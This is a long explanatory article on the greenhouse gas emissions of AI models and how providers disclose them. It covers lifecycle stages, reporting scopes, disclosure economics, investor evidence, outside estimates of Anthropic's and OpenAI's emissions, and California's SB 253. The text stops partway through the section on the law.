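# Publishing the Lifecycle Emissions of AI: What Providers Gain, Which Standards Apply and Why the Figures Are Hard to Compare

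## What a lifecycle emissions disclosure contains and who publishes one

A lifecycle emissions disclosure is a company's published account of the greenhouse gas emissions a product causes, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. For an AI model, the account would cover making the chips, building the data centres, training the model, answering users' prompts and scrapping worn-out equipment. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model or offers it to users, is the one in a position to publish this account, whether or not it owns the data centres. Few providers publish anything so complete. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta report yearly totals for the whole company. The French developer Mistral has published a study of one model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, had published no company-wide figures by August 2026.

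Emissions figures come in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale by their warming effect. For example, powering a data centre with natural gas emits carbon dioxide from the turbines and methane from leaks in the wells and pipelines that supply them. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meta, which is turning to gas for some of its data centres, wants to offset part of that methane by paying for cleaner gas production elsewhere, as Harder reported in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (2026).

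### The stages of a model's life

A model's lifecycle emissions begin before the model exists, when factories make chips and build them into servers, and ships and trucks carry the servers to the data centre. Emissions from making, transporting and disposing of hardware and buildings are called embodied emissions. Meta (2025) describes the servers in its data centres as a significant source of these emissions, and one that is hard to measure because the supply chains are complex and suppliers provide little data. Meta's engineers have started using AI to improve their figures, which are still estimates.

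Building the data centre adds emissions from concrete, steel and cooling equipment. Company accounts record these largely under capital goods, the category for buildings and long-lived equipment. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's emissions in this category grew 58 percent in 2025. A data centre outlasts any one model and serves many models, as well as work unrelated to AI. Assigning a share of its construction emissions to one model therefore requires an allocation, a rule for dividing shared emissions among products, users or years.

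Developers then run experiments, many of which fail or lead nowhere, before they settle on a design. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) revisits a 2019 study that illustrates how much this stage can emit. Emma Strubell, a co-author of both papers, and her 2019 colleagues estimated that one automated search for a better model design emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, fuel included. The smallest training run in the same study emitted 11.8 kilograms. Journalists reported the five-car figure as the emissions from training AI models in general, but it applied to a rare and very large search whose result other developers could reuse. Providers choose whether to include such a search in the resulting model's footprint, and a reader who does not know whether it was included can misjudge the footprint by a very large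 factor.

Some emissions figures for the final training run are public. Luccioni and colleagues cite 1,248 tonnes of CO2e for Google's Gemma family and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family. Among the models they found data for, training used between 0.8 and 3,500 megawatt-hours of electricity. Emissions varied even more, because a megawatt-hour from a coal-heavy grid causes many times the emissions of one from a hydroelectric dam.

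Inference, the answering of prompts, starts after training and continues as long as people use the model, so its share of lifecycle emissions grows with the model's popularity. Luccioni and colleagues report that 1,000 queries use between 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny language model and 3,426 watt-hours for Command-R Plus, a large one. Those figures cover only the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

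Disposal is the stage outsiders know least about. Owners typically use a GPU for four years before discarding or repurposing it, according to the Brookings think tank's commentary *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025), and information on what happens to the old chips is lacking.

During training and inference, fans, pumps, chillers and power converters draw power as well as the chips. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the servers use 1,000 megawatt-hours for a training run at a site with a PUE of 1.2, the whole site uses 1,200. A data centre with a low PUE can still have very high emissions, because the ratio does not reflect the source of the electricity. PUE can also rise when a data centre cuts its water use. Axios' *AI boom puts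 Big Tech's transparency to the test*, from July 2026, describes companies replacing cooling methods that use a lot of water with ones that use more electricity.

### The three scopes

Companies that report yearly totals instead sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for instance from gas turbines it runs at its own data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, such as grid electricity for Google's servers. Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers and customers, such as those from making the chips Meta buys.

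The same emissions can fall under different scopes for different companies. SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, powers its Colossus data centres near Memphis with gas turbines, and Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use their computing capacity. The turbines' emissions may be Scope 1 for their operator but Scope 3 for the tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from other companies, and Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, point out that the two could classify most of their emissions as supply-chain emissions. A report limited to Scopes 1 and 2 might then show a very large AI developer with emissions similar to those of a medium-sized office tenant.

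### Four kinds of disclosure

Most large companies publish a corporate inventory, which is the company's total emissions in a year, sorted by scope. It shows whether the company emits more than it did the year before and whether it is keeping its climate pledges, but not how much of the total is due to AI. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre emissions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that "there's no line item for AI" in most or any of the industry's reports.

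Amazon's latest reported emissions were 16 percent higher than the year before, but the total covers its online shop, including warehouses and deliveries, as well as its data centres, so it doesn't show how much AI's emissions grew. With all other emissions held constant, AI's emissions would have grown by 160 percent if they made up a tenth of the earlier total, or by 32 percent if they made up half. Many other growth rates are possible if emissions from deliveries changed too.

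The problem is much smaller at a company that does little besides AI. An inventory from OpenAI or Anthropic, if it included Scope 3, would be close to an AI footprint, which is one reason the lack of such an inventory matters so much to researchers.

Site-level data are figures for a single data centre, usually its electricity and water use. They matter most to neighbours, utilities and local officials, who want to know how much of each the building will use. An outsider who knows a site's electricity use and the emissions intensity of the local grid can estimate the site's emissions. But Masanet's difficulty also applies to a single site, since the same halls may be used to train a model or stream films.

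A model footprint gives the emissions that a provider attributes to one model. It may cover only the final training run, as the Llama and Gemma figures do, or also include hardware, experiments and use. Customers and researchers can use it to examine the emissions from building a model and where they came from. They can compare two models' footprints only if both providers used the same system boundary, which is the list of stages and equipment included in the calculation.

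Ordinary users ask for a per-prompt figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in mid-2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, and Google has since published a more detailed figure for its Gemini assistant. Such a figure helps a person decide whether to worry about the impact of another query, and a company can multiply it by the number of prompts its staff send to estimate roughly how much electricity those prompts use. But it can't replace a full lifecycle figure. Brookings notes that Altman's figure leaves out training. Converting it to emissions also requires knowing which grids supplied the power. BSR, a sustainability consultancy, advises companies not to present narrow measures such as energy per token (a token is a fragment of a word) as a complete product footprint.

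### Who publishes what in December 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for roughly two thirds of the power capacity in one ranking of the 15 largest data-centre companies, so their disclosure practices largely determine the industry's. All four publish corporate emissions inventories. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, compared their environmental disclosures for Axios in July 2026 and ranked the companies on transparency, not environmental performance. The table shows the ranking alongside the emissions increases that Harder collected from each company's latest report.

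| Company | Latest yearly rise in emissions | Place in the July 2026 ranking | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 45% | First | The only one to publish the water that power plants use to generate its electricity |
| Google | 18% | Second, level with Microsoft | No companywide figure for water efficiency |
| Microsoft | 25% | Second, level with Google | New power and water figures for individual data centres |
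| Amazon | 16% | Last | Fewest figures of the four, and no total for electricity use |

Much of this ranking depends on water reporting. Meta leads in large part because it discloses the water that power plants use on its behalf, and the importance of that disclosure is debatable. De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 figures that this indirect use was about 24 times the water used by its data centres. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, which researches water, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies to account for that water, though he thought the question legitimate. For emissions, the most serious gap in the table is Amazon's missing electricity total. Without it, outsiders cannot check the company's Scope 2 figure, which S&P Global (2026) found had spiked in 2025.

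De Vries-Gao made the ranking before Meta published its newest report on 19 November 2026. Harder found that Meta was still the only company to disclose the water used to generate its electricity, so the main reason it ranked first still holds. The report also gives two totals for Meta's 2025 emissions, which are 11.9 million tonnes of CO2e after accounting for its clean power contracts (the market-based figure) and 21.7 million using the average emissions of local grids (the location-based figure). Clancy adds that Meta's Scope 3 emissions are now more than double their 2021 level, with purchased goods and services up 36 percent in one year. She ties that growth directly to building data centres, which is about as close as Meta's inventory comes to a figure for AI.

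Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* puts the emissions the company avoided in 2025 at seven times its 2019 footprint, the baseline for its climate goals. Google calculates avoided emissions by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. The result depends on what Google assumes would have happened otherwise, so a reader should not subtract it from the company's emissions inventory.

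Among the companies known chiefly for their models, Mistral has gone furthest in disclosing emissions. In 2025 it published a lifecycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, a study that adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. A few months later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 developers on their openness, listed ten that disclose none of the key information on environmental impact: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Google and Mistral are probably on the list because the index covers the building of a company's current main model, whereas Google's published figure concerned prompts and Mistral's concerned an older model. A single disclosure soon goes out of date when a provider replaces its models every few months.

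OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are the large companies that lack emissions disclosures. In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published neither emissions nor sustainability reports, and that SpaceX had not addressed its emissions in the filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic told them it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, to measure its company-wide footprint. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Both were preparing for a Californian law that required large companies to report in November. *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), the guidance from the state's air regulator, CARB, for these first reports, covers only Scopes 1 and 2.

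Critics had not found anything the companies may have filed. Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, wrote in the week of the deadline that Anthropic had never disclosed any energy, emissions or environmental data. On 4 December, Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, wrote that they had found no information from OpenAI on its global sustainability impacts. Neither source is neutral, since Joshi campaigns against the industry's use of fossil fuels, and Nowak and van Veen work for ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, which had just taken OpenAI to the UN's human rights experts. According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), the two organisations ask in their complaint, among other things, what information the company has to share.

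In the meantime, outsiders have to estimate. Leitmotiv puts OpenAI's additional emissions from 2026 to 2030 at 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nowak and van Veen describe this as more than the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland, but the OpenAI figure covers five years. Spread evenly, it is about 23 million tonnes a year, in the same range as Meta's location-based total. Only OpenAI has the data to show whether the estimate is right or badly wrong.

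### How disclosure rose and fell

Providers used to disclose more. Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025, from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, by what their developers had made public. Direct disclosure meant reporting energy use or emissions. Indirect disclosure meant releasing the model itself or details of the computing behind it, which others could use to estimate those figures. The remaining models had no disclosure.

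Up to 2018, no developer disclosed directly, and 17 percent of the models allowed an indirect estimate. Openness then grew as researchers became aware of the problem and more developers released their models for download. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of that year's notable models. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, more developers turned commercial and kept their methods private, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new notable models again came with no disclosure. The 10 percent is a generous count, because a rough estimate based on the rated power of a developer's chips and a national average for the grid was enough to qualify as direct disclosure.

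The same paper also looks at model usage, using traffic data published by OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers reach many companies' models. In May 2025, 84 percent of the tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14 percent through models with indirect disclosure and 2 percent through models with direct disclosure. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. These figures cover one month on one platform and leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini in the companies' own apps. They also predate Google's per-prompt figure and Mistral's study, so a new count could well show more disclosure, particularly for Google's models.

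When providers published no figures, people relied on poorly supported estimates. Luccioni and colleagues traced the widespread claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search, to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. Hennessy, who had no connection with OpenAI, said that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search. The 3 watt-hours came from multiplying Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search by ten. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that the researchers read in April 2025, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and 5 called for transparency or caution. Altman's later figure was about a ninth as large, but he gave no method for it, so readers could not check it either.

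## What publishing gains with customers, investors and the public

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have become some of the most valuable companies in the world without publishing an emissions total. In theory, withholding the figure should have hurt them, since customers and investors who care about emissions have reason to suspect a company that won't give one. The harm depends on how many customers and investors care, and a provider will publish only if withholding the figure hurts it more than publishing does.

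### Why silence should look bad

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows several facts about a product and chooses which to tell a buyer. The salesman cannot lie, because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false claims. If telling costs nothing and the buyer notices when a fact is left out, the buyer assumes that the missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by telling everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion that year. Economists call this unravelling, because each company that publishes makes silence look worse for the rest.

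Suppose four AI providers, A, B, C and D, have footprints of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Buyers know the four values but not which provider has which, so they assume that any provider that doesn't publish has the average footprint of all those that don't. A provider earns an extra $1 million for each unit by which buyers' estimate of its footprint falls. Publishing is free.

| Silent providers | Footprint buyers assume for each | Who gains by publishing |
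|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2.5 | A gains $1.5 million, B gains $0.5 million |
| C, D | 3.5 | C gains $0.5 million |
| D | 4 | Nobody |

D never publishes, but buyers can work out its footprint anyway.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to this kind of model. If publishing costs $1 million, A still publishes because it gains $1.5 million. Buyers then assume a footprint of 3 for each of the others. B has no reason to publish its footprint of 2, because the $1 million it would gain only covers the cost, and C and D would gain even less. Only A, the cleanest provider, publishes, so buyers overestimate B's footprint and underestimate D's.

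The outcome also depends on how much buyers care about emissions. If each unit were worth $500,000 instead of $1 million, A would gain $750,000 by going first, which is less than the cost of publishing, so nobody would publish. If buyers ignored emissions, nobody would have a reason to publish even if it cost nothing.

Buyers must also believe that the provider has a figure to hide. Suppose that publishing is free but half of all providers of each size have never measured their footprints. Providers that know their footprint is 1 or 2 publish it. The silent group is then the unmeasured half of the 1s and 2s and all of the 3s and 4s, with an average footprint of about 2.8. A provider that knows its footprint is 3 looks slightly better by not publishing, so the unravelling stops halfway. AI has been close to this case. Anthropic was still working on measuring its company-wide footprint in August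 2026, so an investor who noticed the missing figure could not tell whether it was bad or did not exist. That uncertainty fades once a law forces a company to measure.

Milgrom also assumes that the salesman cannot lie, but readers could not check the 0.34 watt-hours that Sam Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query. A sceptical buyer may treat a low figure published without a method much like no figure at all.

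Companies may also keep quiet because they don't know what their audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) raises this possibility against the unravelling argument. American AI companies have reason to be unsure, since some investors want detailed emissions figures while Republican lawmakers around the country have attacked investing based on environmental criteria. Kristin Hull, the founder of the Californian investment firm Nia Impact Capital, told Raimonde and Maxwell that American investors had retreated because they feared retaliation.

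### What publishing costs an AI provider

The most distinctive drawback of publishing for an AI company is that rivals can work out how much its service is used. Google's figure for the median Gemini text prompt is 0.24 watt-hours. If a provider published that number along with a yearly total of 0.5 terawatt-hours for the same prompts, a rival could divide the total by the per-prompt figure and get about 2.1 trillion prompts a year, or 5.7 billion a day. If the provider reported 0.12 watt-hours and 0.6 terawatt-hours the next year, the rival would get 5 trillion prompts and know that usage had grown by about 140 percent while the energy per prompt had halved. Companies often guard that kind of information, especially before a share sale.

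The rival's count would probably be too high, because Google's figure is a median and a small number of very long prompts can pull the average well above it. If the average were twice the median, the true count in the first year would be about 1 trillion. Publishing a median without an average therefore partly conceals the true count, but it also makes the figure less useful for estimating total emissions.

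Training figures can also help a rival estimate how much computing went into a model. If the rival knows which chips the developer used and roughly how much power they draw, it can convert the energy used in training into chip-hours and base its estimate on those.

Boris Gamazaychikov, co-founder of Sustainable AI Group, which advises companies on AI's environmental impacts, told Axios that there is "a bit of a reluctance to share" because of competition and because the large companies' shares trade publicly. Competition explains the lack of model and prompt figures much better than the lack of corporate inventories. Google, Microsoft and Meta compete in AI and still publish inventories every year. An inventory combines emissions from prompts, training, construction and offices, so a rival can learn little from it about any one product.

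Measuring also takes staff and time. Raimonde and Maxwell found that Anthropic had hired a veteran of the software company Salesforce to help build its sustainability reporting and was looking for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting. OpenAI was advertising for a head of environmental and social reporting. Both companies have to pay for some of this work anyway to comply with California's law, which makes any further voluntary figure cheaper to produce. Deciding what to count is harder. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the US, told the reporters that no standardised way yet exists to measure the emissions from training a model or making its hardware. A provider that publishes first therefore has to choose a method and defend it.

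### Evidence from other industries

No published study measures what an AI provider gains or loses by publishing its emissions. The best-known evidence on the value of disclosure comes from data on large American companies that is almost twenty years old. *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures* (Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz, 2014) uses the 2006 to 2008 emissions figures that S&P 500 companies voluntarily gave to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that gathers climate data for investors. Public figures existed for 550 of the 1,365 company-years in the sample.

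The researchers compared companies' market values with their emissions, adjusting for assets, liabilities, operating income and industry. They also modelled each company's decision to disclose, because companies that disclose differ from those that don't. Each additional tonne of emissions was associated with a market value $212 lower. Other things being equal, a company at the 75th percentile for emissions was worth $1.4 billion less than one at the 25th percentile.

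Much of the evidence for this penalty came from heavy industry. Matsumura and colleagues separated companies that a new federal rule would soon require to report their emissions, such as fossil-fuel suppliers and large direct emitters, from those that were exempt. Among the exempt companies, the estimated penalty was about the same size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although some alternative tests did detect one. Most software companies at the time would have been exempt, but an AI company that runs its own gas turbines looks more like the companies the rule covered.

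To estimate the value of disclosure itself, the researchers matched companies that published their emissions with similar ones that did not. The publishers' median market value was about $2.3 billion higher, a large gap given that the median publisher was worth about $16 billion. The gap in average value was even larger, ranging from about $5 billion to almost $14 billion depending on the method.

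Some of the $2.3 billion may be a reward for being clean rather than for publishing. Matsumura and colleagues could not match companies on their emissions, because some had not published any figures, so they used outside ratings of environmental conduct instead. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to publish and to have a high share price. In one of the matched samples, the publishers had an average operating income of $3.8 billion, against $2.7 billion for the others. The final estimates adjust for income, but they cannot account for everything that makes a company willing to publish.

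Japan's government collected emissions figures from companies whether or not they answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, which made it possible to study disclosure separately from emissions. *Disclosure effects, carbon emissions and corporate value* (2014) used those compulsory filings for more than 1,000 companies. Heavier emitters had lower market values, and companies that voluntarily described how they managed their emissions had higher ones. The association between disclosure and higher value was stronger among the heavier emitters. Companies chose whether to answer, so differences in management could explain part of this result too.

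Investors can also estimate emissions that a company does not publish. Paul Griffin and two co-authors used a model to predict the emissions from 2006 to 2009 of US and Canadian companies that did not publish theirs. They found that higher emissions were associated with lower company value, whether or not the company published. This fits the theory only partly, because investors who can make a good estimate don't need to assume the worst, so an average company loses less by staying silent. Most accounting studies had linked lower emissions to higher company value by the time *Firm-value effects of carbon emissions and carbon disclosures* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined the question for Taiwan.

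The companies' own behaviour fits the unravelling argument better. Matsumura and colleagues found that a company was more likely to disclose when a larger share of its industry already did, and much more likely if it had disclosed the year before. AI developers face little of this peer pressure while most of them publish nothing about their current models.

Researchers have used mandatory disclosure laws, which avoid the problem of self-selection, to test whether disclosure lowers emissions. Benedikt Downar and co-authors (2021) studied a British rule that, from 2013, made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. They compared emissions from British companies' industrial sites with those of similar European companies that the rule did not cover. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.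 Sorabh Tomar (2023) examined the US programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions, and found that facilities cut them by 7.9 percent after the data became public. The evidence suggested that managers had compared their plants with those of competitors and seen room to improve.

These reductions benefit the public more than the company that publishes. In the British case, the unchanged margins suggest that compliance did little financial harm, but they don't show that it was profitable either. It is also unclear whether the effect would carry over to AI, because the studies covered industrial sites that burn fuel or release gases directly, whereas most AI providers cause emissions largely through purchased electricity and hardware. And benchmarking works only if providers calculate their figures the same way.

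### Investors and the 2026 share sales

SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026 after saying very little about the climate. Its revised filing listed water scarcity as a business risk but did not discuss emissions, and it mentioned the company's dependence on natural gas when discussing regulation, as Gizmodo noted. Raimonde and Maxwell found no sign that the limited disclosure, or the heavy criticism of the company's gas turbines near Memphis, had hurt the sale. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at the Yale School of Management, asked them why a company would raise a large risk when the law did not require it and shareholders had not asked: "then what incentive do I really have to talk about it?"

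Anthropic's share sale in November was a harder test, because the company presents itself as unusually responsible and the criticism came just before investors had to decide. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported on a purchase of gas-fired generators nine days before the shares began trading. *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) reported that it was the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI lab, and that Greenpeace accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to help with "throwing the planet into the climate furnace". Anthropic still raised about $81 billion, in what *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) called the biggest initial public offering of all time.

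Investors knew that Anthropic would burn natural gas, but they had no figure in tonnes of CO2e. *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company's filing described spending risks connected with fossil fuels. Before the filing came out, Gizmodo relayed reports that it would also acknowledge the public backlash against AI. Investors could price the risk of expensive gas or local protests without an emissions figure, and many may have thought that was enough.

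The two sales show that a very large AI company can raise money without publishing its emissions, but they can't show that not publishing had no effect on the share price. If it had lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the company would have lost roughly $800 million, and nobody could have detected the effect in a single sale because so many other things influenced the price. Investors also knew that Californian law would soon require some emissions figures from large companies, so the lack of figures looked temporary.

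Companies used to act as though investors would reward them for climate commitments. Raimonde and Maxwell recall that the ride-hailing company Lyft bought carbon offsets and promised to run entirely on renewable energy before it went public in 2019. Investor demand has since fallen. Environmental, social and governance funds attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025. Many banks also left an alliance for cutting the emissions they finance, and the alliance then shut down. Amanda Urquiza, a lawyer who advises companies before they go public, said big institutional investors no longer apply the pressure they used to.

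Some investors still want climate disclosure, however. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management, a sustainable investor, told the reporters that about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders had recently voted for better climate disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s but more than before the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Trillium was reviewing OpenAI and Anthropic against its investment criteria. Hull said that European investors were asking about emissions no less often than before. Providers that want money from these investors have a reason to publish, but so far they have been able to raise plenty elsewhere.

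### Customers and neighbours

A company that uses AI needs its provider's emissions data for its own accounts, because those emissions count towards its Scope 3. Sasha Luccioni, who led the paper *Misinformation by Omission* and co-founded Sustainable AI Group with Gamazaychikov, told Raimonde and Maxwell that many businesses want to consider sustainability when they choose AI but are "just flying blind". When her group assesses the climate impact of leading closed models, it has to use downloadable models as substitutes, and the result may be far from the real figure.

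Gamazaychikov expects customers such as consumer brands to push technology companies towards transparency, and told Axios that "it's going to take business to make this happen". He and Luccioni know what their clients ask for, but they also sell the advice such clients would need. Evidence that a large customer has switched providers over missing emissions data would be more convincing, but neither gave an example.

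Emissions from ordinary office use may be too small to motivate customers to ask for data. Google's figure for the median Gemini text prompt is 0.03 grams of CO2e. If a company's 10,000 employees each sent 20 such prompts on 230 working days, they would cause about 1.4 tonnes a year, which would hardly be noticeable in the company's inventory. A provider with a low figure can use it to reassure such customers. But Google's figure excludes the energy used for training, and it is a poor guide to the emissions of software agents that work for hours on one task. Customers who run many such agents have the most reason to ask for data.

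Communities near data centres have more leverage than most customers because local opposition can delay or stop a project. On a Heatmap podcast recorded after the 2026 midterm elections, the former federal energy regulator Allison Clements said that almost all Americans dislike the industry, and that residents often hear about a data centre only after the developer has settled its location, power supply and tax arrangements. Her guest, Chris Crosby, who runs the developer Compass Data Centers, agreed that all the local concerns are legitimate and need an answer. He suggested that communities ask for noise studies at the property line and a minimum distance between the buildings and their neighbours.

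A lifecycle emissions disclosure addresses almost none of those questions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but noise and exhaust fumes affect the people who live nearby. Residents also worry about higher electricity bills, and Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to cover price increases that its demand causes. To win over neighbours, a provider would do better to publish figures for the individual site, including air pollution from its turbines, than a footprint for its model.

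### When outsiders supply the number

Emissions figures for a provider can reach the news even if it publishes none. Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimated that electricity for the company's data centres could cause 32 million tonnes of CO2e in 2028, with a range of 17 to 38 million. The group used public information on Anthropic's contracts to link between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of computing capacity to particular sites, out of the 15 gigawatts that the company had contracted by October. It then worked out which power plants were likely to supply those sites and concluded that 87 percent of the electricity would come from gas and 11 percent from coal.

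The estimate leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, so the full footprint of these sites would be larger. The group assumes that gas and coal plants will increase their output to meet the new demand, and gives Anthropic no credit for wind and solar power already on the grid. This is a defensible way to estimate the effect of adding a data centre, but it gives a higher result than the usual location-based method. By the group's figures, Anthropic's electricity would be about 35 percent more carbon-intensive than the US average. At the US average, the same amount of electricity would cause roughly 23 million tonnes of emissions.

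The group adds that Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed the combined Scope 2 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta. In the reports it used, those were 15, 12 and 5.9 million tonnes respectively, or 32.9 million in total. Its central estimate for Anthropic is slightly lower than that total, so only the upper part of its range supports the claim. The group is also comparing a forecast for Anthropic with past, location-based figures for the other three companies.

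Anthropic has the data to correct the estimate, but whether it would want to depends on what the data show. In the example of the four providers, buyers assumed that a silent company was average for its group, whereas here they have a specific estimate for the company. Publishing a forecast of 20 million tonnes, with the reasoning behind it, would make Anthropic look much better, but if it expected 38 million, it would be more comfortable staying silent. Readers who recognise that incentive should become more suspicious the longer Anthropic leaves the estimate unanswered, although it may also be staying silent to protect its plans for new data centres.

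At the $212 a tonne that Matsumura and colleagues found, emissions of 32 million tonnes a year would lower a company's value by about $6.8 billion, less than half a percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Yoder reports for Anthropic. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from a different period and different industries. But such a small effect helps explain why investors who expected very fast growth might not wait for an emissions report.

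Other outsiders produce rankings. *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), by the American campaign group Climate Power, appeared ten days before trading began. The claim was based on the group's own tracker of data-centre air pollution, which harms the lungs and hearts of people nearby. A company's rank for air pollution can differ from its rank for greenhouse gases, so readers cannot reliably infer anything about CO2e from the headline. Many will not notice the difference, and Anthropic has published no emissions total that would help them see it.

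Estimates like these can also persist for years, as the 3 watt-hour claim about ChatGPT did. If Altman's later figure is right, OpenAI let people believe a number that was much too high when it could have corrected it in a sentence.

### How the press treats a published figure

Mistral's and Google's disclosures drew attention in 2025, but the coverage was mixed. Ars Technica presented Mistral's study of its Large 2 model as a measure of how much AI was hurting the planet, even though the emissions from a single prompt were small. MIT Technology Review welcomed Google's figure for a Gemini prompt as a first from a large AI company. The Verge focused on researchers who called Google's water figure misleading because it left out the water that power plants use. Publishing a detailed method makes a figure more useful, but it also gives critics specific points to challenge. The credit for disclosing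 can also be brief, as it was for Mistral, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index listed among the non-disclosers within months.

Criticism was sharper in the summer of 2026, when Google and Amazon released their annual reports a day apart. The campaigner Ketan Joshi accused both of "efficiency-washing", meaning they highlighted improving efficiency while their total emissions rose. Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, repeated the accusation. Google's report included the Gemini figures and a new measure of emissions per chip. Google also changed its measure of carbon intensity to include part of its supply chain and restated earlier years to match. On the new measure, emissions per gigawatt-hour fell from 620.2 tonnes to 328.6, but Google's energy use grew so fast over the same period that its emissions still increased.

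Google's headline total of 14.5 million tonnes leaves out some Scope 3 emissions that its climate target does not cover, and Latitude Media puts the full total at about 19 million. The headline total is 81 percent higher than in 2019. If the fall in intensity is also measured from 2019, as seems likely from the figures, Google's energy use must have grown to about 3.4 times its 2019 level. A reader who saw only the intensity figure would think that emissions were falling.

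The charge is fair as a criticism of emphasis, but Google did not hide the increase. Joshi and the reporters could point to the rising total because Google had printed it in the same report. In Milgrom's theory, a salesman whose buyer can't tell what is missing reports the favourable facts and withholds the rest. This suggests that a per-prompt figure deserves suspicion when the provider gives it without a total, as Altman did. With both numbers, the reader can see the efficiency gain and the growth that outran it. However, Google's report still lacks a separate total for AI.

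Amazon published less and was still accused of efficiency-washing. It reported emissions of about 81 million tonnes and pointed to a 38 percent fall since 2019 in emissions per dollar of revenue, a ratio that improves whenever sales grow faster than emissions. It published no energy figure per query. Latitude Media also criticized Amazon for secrecy, writing that it continued its habit of disclosing far less than its peers.

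## Laws that make companies report their emissions

On 7 October 2023 California became the first US state to require large companies in general to report their emissions, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) covers greenhouse gases, and Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) covers the financial risks that climate change poses to a company. SB 253 applies even to AI developers that have never published a figure, but the public may still learn little about them. A court blocked part of the law the day before the first reports were due, and the rest leaves room for a developer to omit rented data centres from its report.

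### Who has to report in California

SB 253, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *§ 38532*, requires companies to report their emissions if they are formed under US law, have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and do business in California. The law applies equally to privately held developers and to public companies such as Google and Microsoft. Companies must report emissions wherever they occur, so a Californian company must include those from a data centre in Texas. Developers formed abroad, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, do not have to report unless an American subsidiary passes the revenue test itself.

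Almost any large AI provider in the US does business in California. According to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*, a company meets the definition if its main office is in the state or if its sales to customers there exceed a set amount. In 2024 that amount was $735,019 or a quarter of the company's total sales, whichever was less. A provider with about 3,100 Californians paying $20 a month for a chatbot would exceed $735,019 within a year. The appeals court estimated that the law covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Marketplace puts the number at about 2,500, including the big AI companies.

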